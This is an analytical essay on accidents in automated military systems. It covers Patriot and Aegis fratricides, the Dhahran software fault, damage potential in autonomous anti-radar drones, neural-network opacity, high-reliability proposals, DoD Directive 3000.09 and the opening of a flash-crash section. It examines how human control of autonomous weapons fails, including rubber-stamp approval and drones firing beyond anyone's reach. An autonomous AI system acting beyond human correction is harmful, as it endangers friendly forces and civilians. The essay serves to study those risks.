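After losing the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots in a standby mode so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The track probably came from electromagnetic interference, perhaps because units had set up their radars in an unusual arrangement. Theodore Postol, a weapons scientist at MIT, proposed that Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

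To prepare for an engagement, the operator switched the battery from standby to ready. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so switching it to ready made it launch a missile. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre writes that investigators never learned why the missile hit the jet, though its seeker may have detected the aircraft after finding no ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board gives a simpler account, in which the system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but it adds that the data are often too limited to establish exact causes.

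| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system showed** | A climbing aircraft | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| **What the crew believed** | A fighter was descending to attack | A missile was coming at their radar | They were preparing to fire |
| **What failed to stop it** | Accurate altitude data, checks among the crew | Classification, IFF, human approval | Tracking, standby mode, the missile's guidance |

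On Perrow's definitions, the loss of the Tornado looks more like a component failure accident than a normal accident, because the damage followed a path that people had foreseen. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it. The weakness of IFF was also known from training exercises. Scharre presents both Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, but he concludes that the IFF failure and the operator's excessive trust were preventable.

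The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory much better. Interference between radars, a standby rule the Army had introduced for safety, and an automatic setting combined in a way the operator did not understand. Because of the rule, the operator made the decision to fire while believing it was only a preparatory step. The rule did not make the outcome worse, since a battery left ready on that setting would presumably have fired as well.

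### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) is the main account of how the bias developed among Patriot crews. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, and MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. In 2004 his team studied the two Patriot shootdowns at the request of General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss in Texas, who worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". The team read the investigators' reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

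Hawley describes two effects of automation bias. People monitor less closely because the machine is monitoring, and when they have to decide, they adopt its recommendation as their own judgment. He counts reliance as bias only when it is unwarranted. It is sensible to rely on a machine that is right in the conditions at hand.

By his account, the Army's problem developed gradually over 25 years. As threats became faster and more varied, engineers gave the Patriot more automatic functions, and the crew's work changed from operating the system to supervising it. The designers left people to deal with whatever the software could not handle, and paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether anyone could perform them. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training did not cover this.

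The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made its users more confident. The culture that followed stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews became good at fixed routines and so felt ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. Army investigators judged the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

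Automation bias also reduces the protection that a person in the loop provides. Scharre describes the Tornado's loss as the failure of three independent systems: the target classification, IFF and the human operator. But the operator was judging from the same screen that showed the wrong classification. Suppose that each of three checks misses one error in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three will miss one error in a million. If the operator always agrees with the screen, only two checks remain, and the figure rises to one in ten thousand, even though a human is still nominally in the loop.

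The crews' trust in the system was reasonable given their training, but that training suited a war with heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board notes that an army under such attack would need a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. In Iraq, the Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. A crew that kept those proportions in mind would have doubted any report of an incoming missile, because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

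It is less clear whether doubt alone would have saved the Tornado. Ding argues that even experienced operators had too little time and information to overrule the software. The Defense Science Board's findings support him. The Board found that data links between air defense systems were weak and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Some batteries had a poor connection even to their own battalion headquarters. A skeptical crew could have held fire, but if the missile had been real, it might have killed them.

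The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake by believing their own impression over accurate data. Telling crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. Crews need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, so someone must first find this out and tell them.

### Aegis crews as the counterexample

Scharre later contrasted Patriot crews with Aegis crews in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that Aegis captains decide in advance what the automation may do in a given situation, and that their crews train intensively and regard each firing as their own decision. This explanation is hopeful because it emphasizes organizational culture. If two services run similarly automated weapons and one has better habits, then accidents are not built into the technology. Scharre's account also matches what the high reliability school found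 on aircraft carriers.

The *Vincennes* was also an Aegis ship, but its crew had little experience of using the system under stress, and the Navy had three decades to learn from the disaster. A more recent shootdown is harder to reconcile with the hopeful version. On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found the accident entirely avoidable and cited a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

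The details resemble those of the Patriot cases. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch on the *Gettysburg* had changed while the jets were returning to their carrier. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts. The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, although several other indications suggested they were friendly aircraft. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Janes quotes the Navy blaming too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not press their doubts on their superiors.

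These are the failings that the high reliability school would look for, so the case supports culture as an explanation. It also shows that a good culture can lapse. Aegis crews in general may have learned from experience since 1988, but this crew had not trained enough with the aircraft around it, and one missed handover was enough to defeat the ship's IFF. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026 (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*), but there are no public findings about the cause, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against any explanation.

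### An argument from exposure

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were the fratricides, a rate of 18 percent. Ding counts three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, apparently by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the target. General Vane called the Army's rate unacceptable. But Patriot crews also had many chances to shoot down friendly aircraft and did not do so. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries and flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft.

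Suppose, for illustration, that a Patriot wrongly shoots at a friendly aircraft in 2 of every million encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through a million of them without an error is 0.999998 raised to the power of one million, or about 14 percent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 86 percent, and the expected number of errors is two. To reduce the chance of any error to 10 percent over the same million encounters, the Army would need an error rate of roughly one in ten million.

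The two mistakes made up 18 percent of engagements but a tiny share of encounters. Their share of engagements was high because real missiles were rare, so there was little other shooting.

This calculation does not depend on interactive complexity or tight coupling, so it would apply equally well to a single faulty switch that people used often enough. Scharre treats this argument and Perrow's as one. He writes that exposure makes unlikely accidents "normal" in complex systems, and his example is a lottery, which somebody wins because so many people buy tickets, without any of the hidden interactions on which Perrow's theory depends.

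The two explanations call for different remedies. If exposure is the problem, an army can reduce the number of encounters or lower the error rate. The Defense Science Board recommended both when it asked for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the IFF system. If hidden interactions are the problem, engineers need to simplify the system or give its crew more time. Perrow's theory also undermines the calculation, because it implies that nobody can know the error rate in advance without foreseeing how the system can fail.

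The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Poor IFF affected many batteries at once, so errors would tend to come in clusters. For a given average rate, clustering raises the chance of a campaign with no fratricides and also of one with many. An army could therefore fight a whole war without an error and learn very little about how bad fratricide might be in the next war.

### Decisions made years earlier

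Ding thinks Perrow's followers and the high reliability school both start too late, because they study systems already in service. He cites research on military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage. His alternative, software development lifecycle theory, is about how armed forces buy and build software. American programs traditionally followed a "waterfall" model, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the product in that order. Users have little say until testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

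This leads to accidents in three ways, according to *Machine Failing*. Contractors produce confusing controls and displays because they do not know how people will use them in combat. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Contractors also miss weaknesses that would appear only in soldiers' actual use of the equipment. When users report a fault, it often goes uncorrected because fixing it would mean reopening decisions made years before.

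For the *Vincennes*, Ding relies mainly on Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, its main contractor, after serving in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. Jaffe says he ended up screaming at his boss over the need for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers replied that the display had little room, that operators already had too much information, that the radar's beam could interfere with the calculation, and that the Navy had never asked for one. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

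These are one participant's memories of an argument almost fifty years old, and the managers' objections had some merit. Ding has firmer evidence in a report by congressional auditors, who did their interviews before the shootdown and so were not judging with hindsight. They criticized the Aegis tests for taking place on land, without firing missiles, and on a version that differed from the one the Navy deployed. The Navy's sea trials were also unrealistic, because crews could guess roughly when and from which direction a threat would appear.

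Jaffe's indicator would have helped only under some explanations of the shootdown. It might have corrected an operator who had done the arithmetic wrong or confused range with altitude. But if Dotterway is right about the track numbers, the indicator would have shown that number 4474 was descending, which was true of the aircraft landing on the carrier, and made the crew more confident of their mistake. Ding's other suggestion, an alert when the system reassigns a number, addresses Dotterway's scenario, but it is easier to propose now than it would have been in 1975.

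Ding also points out that the Fogarty report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA. This is good evidence that the investigators did not examine the contractor's role, but it does not show how large that role was.

On the Patriot, Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who traces the crews' failings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernize the software in 1985 and left most user feedback until the end. Ding seems to claim too much when he attributes the poor IFF to this process. In the public summary of its findings, the Defense Science Board does not blame Raytheon's software for the IFF problem, and it describes identifying friendly aircraft as a weakness that went beyond the Patriot. The Army also had plenty of feedback, because it had seen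 IFF perform badly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Slow development may be part of the explanation, but so may the difficulty of getting several services to pay for a shared problem.

### Dhahran, the McCain and Kabul

Ding's clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In a report excerpted by The Register (2004), congressional auditors found that a software problem had kept the Patriot battery there from tracking the missile. The tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the system ran, according to the same report, quoted in the AI Incident Database.

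The fault in the Patriot system was an arithmetic error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so converting the count to seconds introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After some 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

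Technical specialists already knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding is right that this was not a normal accident, since a single fault that people understood led directly to the failure. But he goes too far in adding that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. An Army that promptly reported how it used its equipment might have corrected the specialists' assumption. The case resembles that of the Babcock & Wilcox memo that never reached the plants. The Patriot community's later confidence also looks odd, since it was based on the Gulf War, which included this failure.

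The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, its commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists when it modernized the system. Sailors told investigators that they often disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident. Crews the Navy surveyed afterward overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

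The *McCain* accident supports Ding's argument better than either shootdown does, because sailors knew that the controls were bad and had developed workarounds long before it happened. It also complicates the high reliability school's advice to let experienced people depart from procedure. The commander had got used to backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. Poor training and fatigue also contributed, and safety investigators found the watchstanders on the bridge "acutely fatigued".

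Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, Kessel Run's engineers made several fixes within 12 hours, first testing them and checking them with the flight planners. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people.

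This is evidence that Kessel Run could repair software quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about safety, as Ding partly admits. It comes from a single 17-day mission in which a planning error might have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport, whereas an error in a Patriot's software can kill a friendly pilot within a minute. Engineers had 12 hours because the work was loosely coupled and could be delayed. Ding doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command and control.

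### Which theory explains which accident

| Explanation | Fits best | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal accidents** | The F/A-18 in 2003; the *Vincennes*, if Dotterway is right | The Tornado and Dhahran, where people knew of the faults |
| **Organizational culture** | The Tornado; the *Gettysburg* | Dhahran, and the displays on the *Vincennes* |
| **Software development** | Dhahran; the *McCain* | The *Gettysburg*; ships and batteries that had the same software and no accident |

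The last entry in the table is the most serious objection to Ding. Nearly all American military software of the period was developed under the waterfall model, so the model cannot explain why one cruiser shot down an airliner while others with Aegis did not. It may explain why accidents were more common across the fleet than they needed to be. To show that, Ding would have to compare accident rates under different ways of developing software, but he has three American accidents and one success. He did choose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the rival theories, which makes his test harder to pass.

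The explanations also overlap more than the table shows. Ding accepts that slow, closed development can leave an armed force with a complex and tightly coupled system. Hawley's account of a trusting culture includes the designers who never found out what the software left for people to do. For the Tornado, at least, a complete explanation needs both the known equipment faults and the training that left the crew unaware of them.

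The explanations differ most over what to change. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot and to train for confusing situations and surprises. Ding replies that such reforms leave crews to cope with whatever the next contractor delivers. Perrow's dilemma about authority applies to both proposals. The Defense Science Board expected future Patriot crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew that stops to question each track might avoid shooting down another Tornado but be too slow against the heavy missile attack for which the Army wanted automation.

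## Four anti-radar weapons and the measure of damage

The Patriot and Aegis crews had to decide how far to trust a machine's picture of the airspace. Between 2014 and 2018, a few analysts asked what Perrow's theory implied for weapons with no one to make that decision. Hardly any such weapons existed, so the analysts drew on reactors, airliners, air defense and thought experiments.

John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was among the earliest. In October 2014 he gave a talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a meeting about human control of weapons. A month later, *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applied normal-accident theory to nuclear weapons. His slides for a 2016 talk, *Unintentional risks*, define such risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended.

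Diplomats at the time were mostly debating who would be legally responsible when a machine attacked the wrong people. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which drew on a meeting that Borrie and Paul Scharre attended, argued that this debate overlooked accidents. It predicted that at least some autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled. It also gave a reason why militaries would put other goals ahead of safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and will not want the weapon to behave too predictably, because the enemy could exploit that. Power plant operators have no such reason to want less predictable equipment.

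### The same error in four weapons

Scharre's 2016 study gives the most detailed version of the argument. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly most of the time and that a commander could use it lawfully in some places, such as under the sea. He then asks how much harm it could do when it fails. His term for this is damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on these factors:

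- the hazard of the task, meaning how heavily armed the weapon is and what it attacks
- the time between the failure and a person's correction
- how fast the weapon attacks
- how much ammunition it carries
- how far it can travel
- how many identical weapons are in use at once

To show how these factors work, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM is an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and homes in on a radar's signal. It can search only a small area, so the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that can circle for over two and a half hours, more than thirty times as long, and dives onto a radar when it finds one. Its operators need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be.

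The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that search a wide area, carry several missiles and return to base. One sends details of each radar to a controller, perhaps with a picture of the surroundings, and fires only if the controller approves, while the other fires on its own.

Now suppose that all four have the same fault and mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one.

| | HARM | Harpy | Drone with approval | Drone without approval |
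|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What a person approves** | One radar | A search area | Each radar | A search area |
| **Time in the air** | 4.5 minutes | Over 2.5 hours | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours |
| **Targets per flight** | One | One | Several | Several |
| **How a person can limit the damage** | Fire no more missiles | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air | Refuse the next request | Perhaps not until it lands |

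The HARM will hit the friendly radar only if the radar is in its narrow field of view during a short flight. The Harpy has far more time and space to find one. The two drones are equally likely to find the friendly radar, but one needs approval from a person, who can refuse or can stop the mission after one mistake. The drone that fires on its own can destroy the radar, look for another and continue until it runs out of missiles.

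Scharre says the Harpy has a greater damage potential than the HARM. By his own definition, this is not quite right for a single weapon, because each can destroy only one target. The Harpy's longer flight makes a mistake more likely but no larger. Its damage potential is greater when a force launches many Harpies. If twenty are in the air when the first goes wrong, the other nineteen may make the same mistake before anyone can stop them, whereas a pilot who fires HARMs one at a time can stop after the first mistake.

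Before firing a HARM, a crew can consider whether the particular radar it is targeting is in the middle of a city, whereas a crew launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in the area as a whole is acceptable.

Drones add another danger because they can return to base. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, but a commander could send an armed drone on patrol during a crisis. If the drone fires on its own, it might correctly identify and destroy an enemy radar and start a war that its owner did not want. One missile would be enough, so the amount of ammunition on board would hardly matter. Damage potential is therefore a better measure of the risk of fratricide than of the risk of escalation.

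A malfunctioning weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer obeys its owner. Friendly forces would have to stay out of its area, as they would if a minefield had been laid there by accident.

### A fleet that shares one fault

A rough formula combines most of Scharre's factors:

wrong strikes = number of weapons × the smaller of (missiles per weapon) and (targets found per hour × hours until correction)

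Suppose an army sends out 100 identical drones with four missiles each. A software fault makes them attack friendly radars, and each drone finds one every ten minutes. If nobody can contact the drones, they fire all 400 missiles at friendly radars in 40 minutes. If commanders recognize the fault and recall them after 20 minutes, the drones fire 200. If only one drone has the fault and nobody can contact it, it fires four.

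Identical software also changes how errors are distributed over time. Suppose that on any given day each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and firing all its missiles at friendly radars. In one version of the fleet, the drones fail independently. In the other, they share a single fault, and the conditions that trigger it in all of them occur on one day in 1,000. Over 100 days of operations, the two fleets compare as follows:

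| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of wrong strikes** | 40 | 40 |
| **Chance of no wrong strikes** | About 1 in 22,000 | About 90 percent |
| **Wrong strikes on a typical bad day** | 4, occasionally 8 | 400 |

The army with independent faults will probably lose a radar within weeks and can then ground the fleet and look for the cause. The army with the shared fault will probably see a perfect record for all 100 days, and may get no warning until every drone fails on the same day.

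Scharre thinks copies of a program are more likely than people to share a fault. Every copy has the same flaws, so conditions that cause an error in one drone will cause it in any other that encounters them. People are "idiosyncratic", and thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Scharre cites estimates that even the best testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

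His best example involves eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The testers obviously knew about the date line, but they had not discovered what it would do to the software. Having separate pilots and computers did not help, because all eight jets ran the same program and met the same condition together.

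If drones with a shared fault are spread over different places, they may meet the condition that triggers it one at a time, which gives commanders a chance to ground the rest. But an enemy who discovers the condition can create it for the whole fleet at once, for instance by transmitting a false signal, which would make the 1 in 1,000 figure meaningless.

### The person as slack

Scharre recommends keeping a person in the loop whenever possible. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling. A drone that must wait after finding each target can't go straight from one mistake to the next, and the controller has time to ask questions, depart from the rules or call off the mission. The controller is a fail-safe because he can prevent later mistakes. Scharre doesn't claim that the controller will prevent the first one, and he says that people may discover a failure only after it has happened.

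This slack makes the drone depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Commanders who expect jamming therefore have a good reason to choose the drone that fires on its own, and they are likely to expect jamming in the wars where they would most want such drones.

The remedy also assumes, as Scharre notes in a footnote, that the controller has enough information to make a real decision and does not approve requests as a formality. His own examples show how easily this assumption fails. The Patriot crew that destroyed the British Tornado had to approve the shot, and did. Scharre also says that giving an inattentive driver of a self-driving car a steering wheel at highway speed is "merely the illusion of control".

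In the example of the 100 drones, the damage depends heavily on the controllers. Suppose each strike now needs approval and commanders again stop the mission after 20 minutes. By then the drones have sent 200 mistaken requests. Controllers who reject nine out of ten of these requests allow 20 wrong strikes, while controllers who accept nine out of ten allow 180, almost as many as the 200 when the drones fired without approval. Controllers who trust the drones may also take longer than 20 minutes to notice a problem, because they will think they are winning.

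Automation bias therefore weakens Scharre's argument about human variety. A hundred controllers will make varied mistakes if they judge for themselves, but they will all repeat the software's mistake if they have learned to accept what the screen shows.

People can also fail in the opposite direction. Scharre describes Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Its airspeed indicators froze in bad weather, so the autopilot disengaged and returned control to the pilots. Within eleven seconds they had correctly identified the problem and the aircraft was flying normally, but they then made a series of errors that stalled it. A fairly minor instrument failure became a disaster after the automation gave control to the pilots, who were supposed to be the backup.

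UNIDIR's paper is more pessimistic than Scharre. It rejects the substitution myth, the belief that automation simply takes over a task a person used to do. In practice, as with the Patriot, the operator must handle whatever the machine can't and predict a machine that becomes harder to understand as it becomes more capable. The paper concludes that a human in the loop is "not a solution in itself", and adds that operators might become scapegoats for weapons they could not reasonably have understood.

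A weaker form of Scharre's comparison survives these objections. Even a controller who approves everything can stop after the first known mistake, whereas nobody can reach the drone to stop it. But the fact that a weapon requires approval is little guide to how much protection the approval gives. An army could measure that protection by showing its controllers false targets during exercises and counting how many they reject.

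### Complex, or only opaque?

When Scharre calls a system complex, he mostly means that its operators will have trouble predicting what it does. Perrow meant, more narrowly, that its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. The difference matters for neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from a very large number of numerical settings. A training process adjusts these settings using examples, rather than engineers writing them by hand. Even the people who build a network often can't say why it gives a particular answer.

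Scharre cites an experiment on neural networks that usually recognized objects about as well as people do. When given images that looked like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. No person would make that mistake, so it is hard to predict where else a network might make one.

But by Perrow's definitions, a mistake of this kind is only a component failure accident, not a system accident. Suppose a drone's network mistakes a bus for a radar truck and the drone destroys the bus. The network is the component that failed, and even if nobody can explain its mistake, anyone could have foreseen that a wrong label would lead to a wrong target.

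Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, argue that Perrow's framework applies to AI and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. They consider current AI systems already highly complex. They expect tight coupling to develop as AI spreads and different algorithms begin to interact directly, with a capacity for harm that nobody will be able to predict. This argument fits Perrow's theory fairly well because it places the danger in the connections between systems rather than inside any one network. However, their prediction is as hard to refute as Perrow's own.

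UNIDIR's paper goes further and calls machine learning systems tightly coupled already, because many rely on a single network that is largely opaque after training. That seems to confuse opacity with tight coupling. A network that sorts photographs for an analyst to check next week may be completely opaque, but it is very loosely coupled, because nothing happens until the analyst acts. The same network would be tightly coupled in a drone that fires on its own.

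Opacity still matters in Perrow's theory, because he listed poorly understood processes among the sources of interactive complexity. If designers don't know what a network is responding to, they can't list everything that might affect it. The UNIDIR paper repeats a possibly apocryphal story about engineers who trained a network to recognize tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a weapon, such a network would link the choice of target to the weather, and the crew would be as unaware of the link as the crew of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was of the path from the oil tank to the engine room. If every drone in a fleet had the same network, a change in the weather could also cause a common-mode failure.

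A neural network is opaque on its own, and connecting it to sensors, weapons and other networks makes interactive complexity more likely. Scharre accepts that more capable networks might handle unfamiliar conditions better, but he notes that a generally intelligent machine could cause more serious problems.

### A high-reliability alternative

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, responded to Perrow from the high reliability school. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he starts from the fact that every AI system has an organization that operates it. In dangerous work, he argues, the people and the machine together must meet the standard of a high reliability organization. He notes that such organizations train constantly, report errors, defer to expertise, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking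 hard enough. They also seek out people who will disagree, always have a small group that understands the current state of the whole operation, and let anyone stop the work.

Dietterich wants AI systems to share these habits. He wants them to detect anomalies and near misses, and he wants engineers to build each system from several different models so that an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. This addresses the problem of the identical fleet by trying to give software some of the variety that Scharre found in people. An army could also put different models in different drones. If it divided three models as evenly as possible among the 100 drones, a fault in one model would cause at most 136 wrong strikes instead of 400. But the army would then have three programs to test and repair, and models trained on the same pictures might still make the same mistakes.

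His second, more restrictive recommendation is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. Dietterich's example is the South Wales Police's use of face recognition at 15 public events. The system found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alerts were wrong. He thinks the police could still use it safely if staff checked every alert. But an American officer whose body camera gave the same alerts would have no time to check them while facing someone who might be armed.

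The software could be identical in both cases, as it could be in Scharre's two drones, and only the slack would differ. By Dietterich's rule, an army should probably not use a drone that nobody can contact, because nobody could notice a near miss or stop the work. UNIDIR's paper similarly questions whether a culture of reliability among operators matters much when the weapon acts almost entirely without them. On this point the high reliability school comes close to Perrow, who also wanted to restrict some technologies.

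Dietterich's third proposal is the least convincing. He suggests that AI monitor the people involved for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and be able to halt operations. That might be useful in a laboratory, but in combat a false detection of hubris could shut down a ship's defenses during an attack, and an enemy would have a strong reason to provoke such an error. The monitor would be the kind of safety device Perrow warned about, one that adds its own ways of failing.

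### Directive 3000.09

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas, then a legal scholar in Copenhagen, applied the theory to regulation. He argued that a technology like AI can disrupt established regulation when many sectors adopt it quickly or when its users are competing. Regulators then have to balance caution against performance while they are still finding out what is safe. Military competition makes this harder, since a country that waits for more evidence may worry that its rivals won't wait.

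The first version of the American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), aimed to minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". As Scharre quotes it, the term means a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The drone strike that starts a war by correctly destroying an enemy radar would probably count if the operators had not meant to attack anything.

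The 2012 text also defined failure broadly, listing causes that included software errors, human error, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, according to UNIDIR's paper. Under this definition, a weapon could fail without any part breaking, and a normal accident would count as a failure.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the 2012 version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, though many people believe the directive requires one. Anyone who wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to go through a demanding review by senior officials, unless an exemption applied. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and kept its aim. The new version is 24 pages,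 up from 15, but adds no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense, and it set up a working group to support the reviews.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes some of the directive's requirements. Operators must have training that explains the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, and its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within a set time and area. Limits on time and area reduce the damage potential of each weapon, but they offer less protection against a fault that many weapons share. For example, a hundred drones could all make the same mistake at around the same time, even if each stayed within its limits.

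On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

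Other Pentagon documents suggest a move toward less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But a person who only monitors has to notice a failure and act before the next shot, so the change would remove much of the slack Scharre relies on.

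The number of weapons is also likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A single software fault may affect only some of these systems if they come from many manufacturers with different software, but it could affect all of them if the Pentagon standardizes the software to save money and simplify training.

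## The 2010 stock market crash and fast interaction between rival machines

Competitors' programs can cause a disaster together even when they share no code and each one does what its owner wanted. The usual example is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the "flash crash". The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall or the recovery. Analysts of autonomous weapons have since asked whether rival armed forces could accidentally start a "flash war".

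### 6 May 2010

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares and trades only electronically.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices volatile and buyers becoming scarce, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Scharre writes that the sale was over within 20 minutes, though it would normally have taken several hours.

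High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. When they resold the contracts, the extra trading raised the volume that set the program's pace. The program's target was 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 did, even if the same few firms were passing contracts back and forth. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

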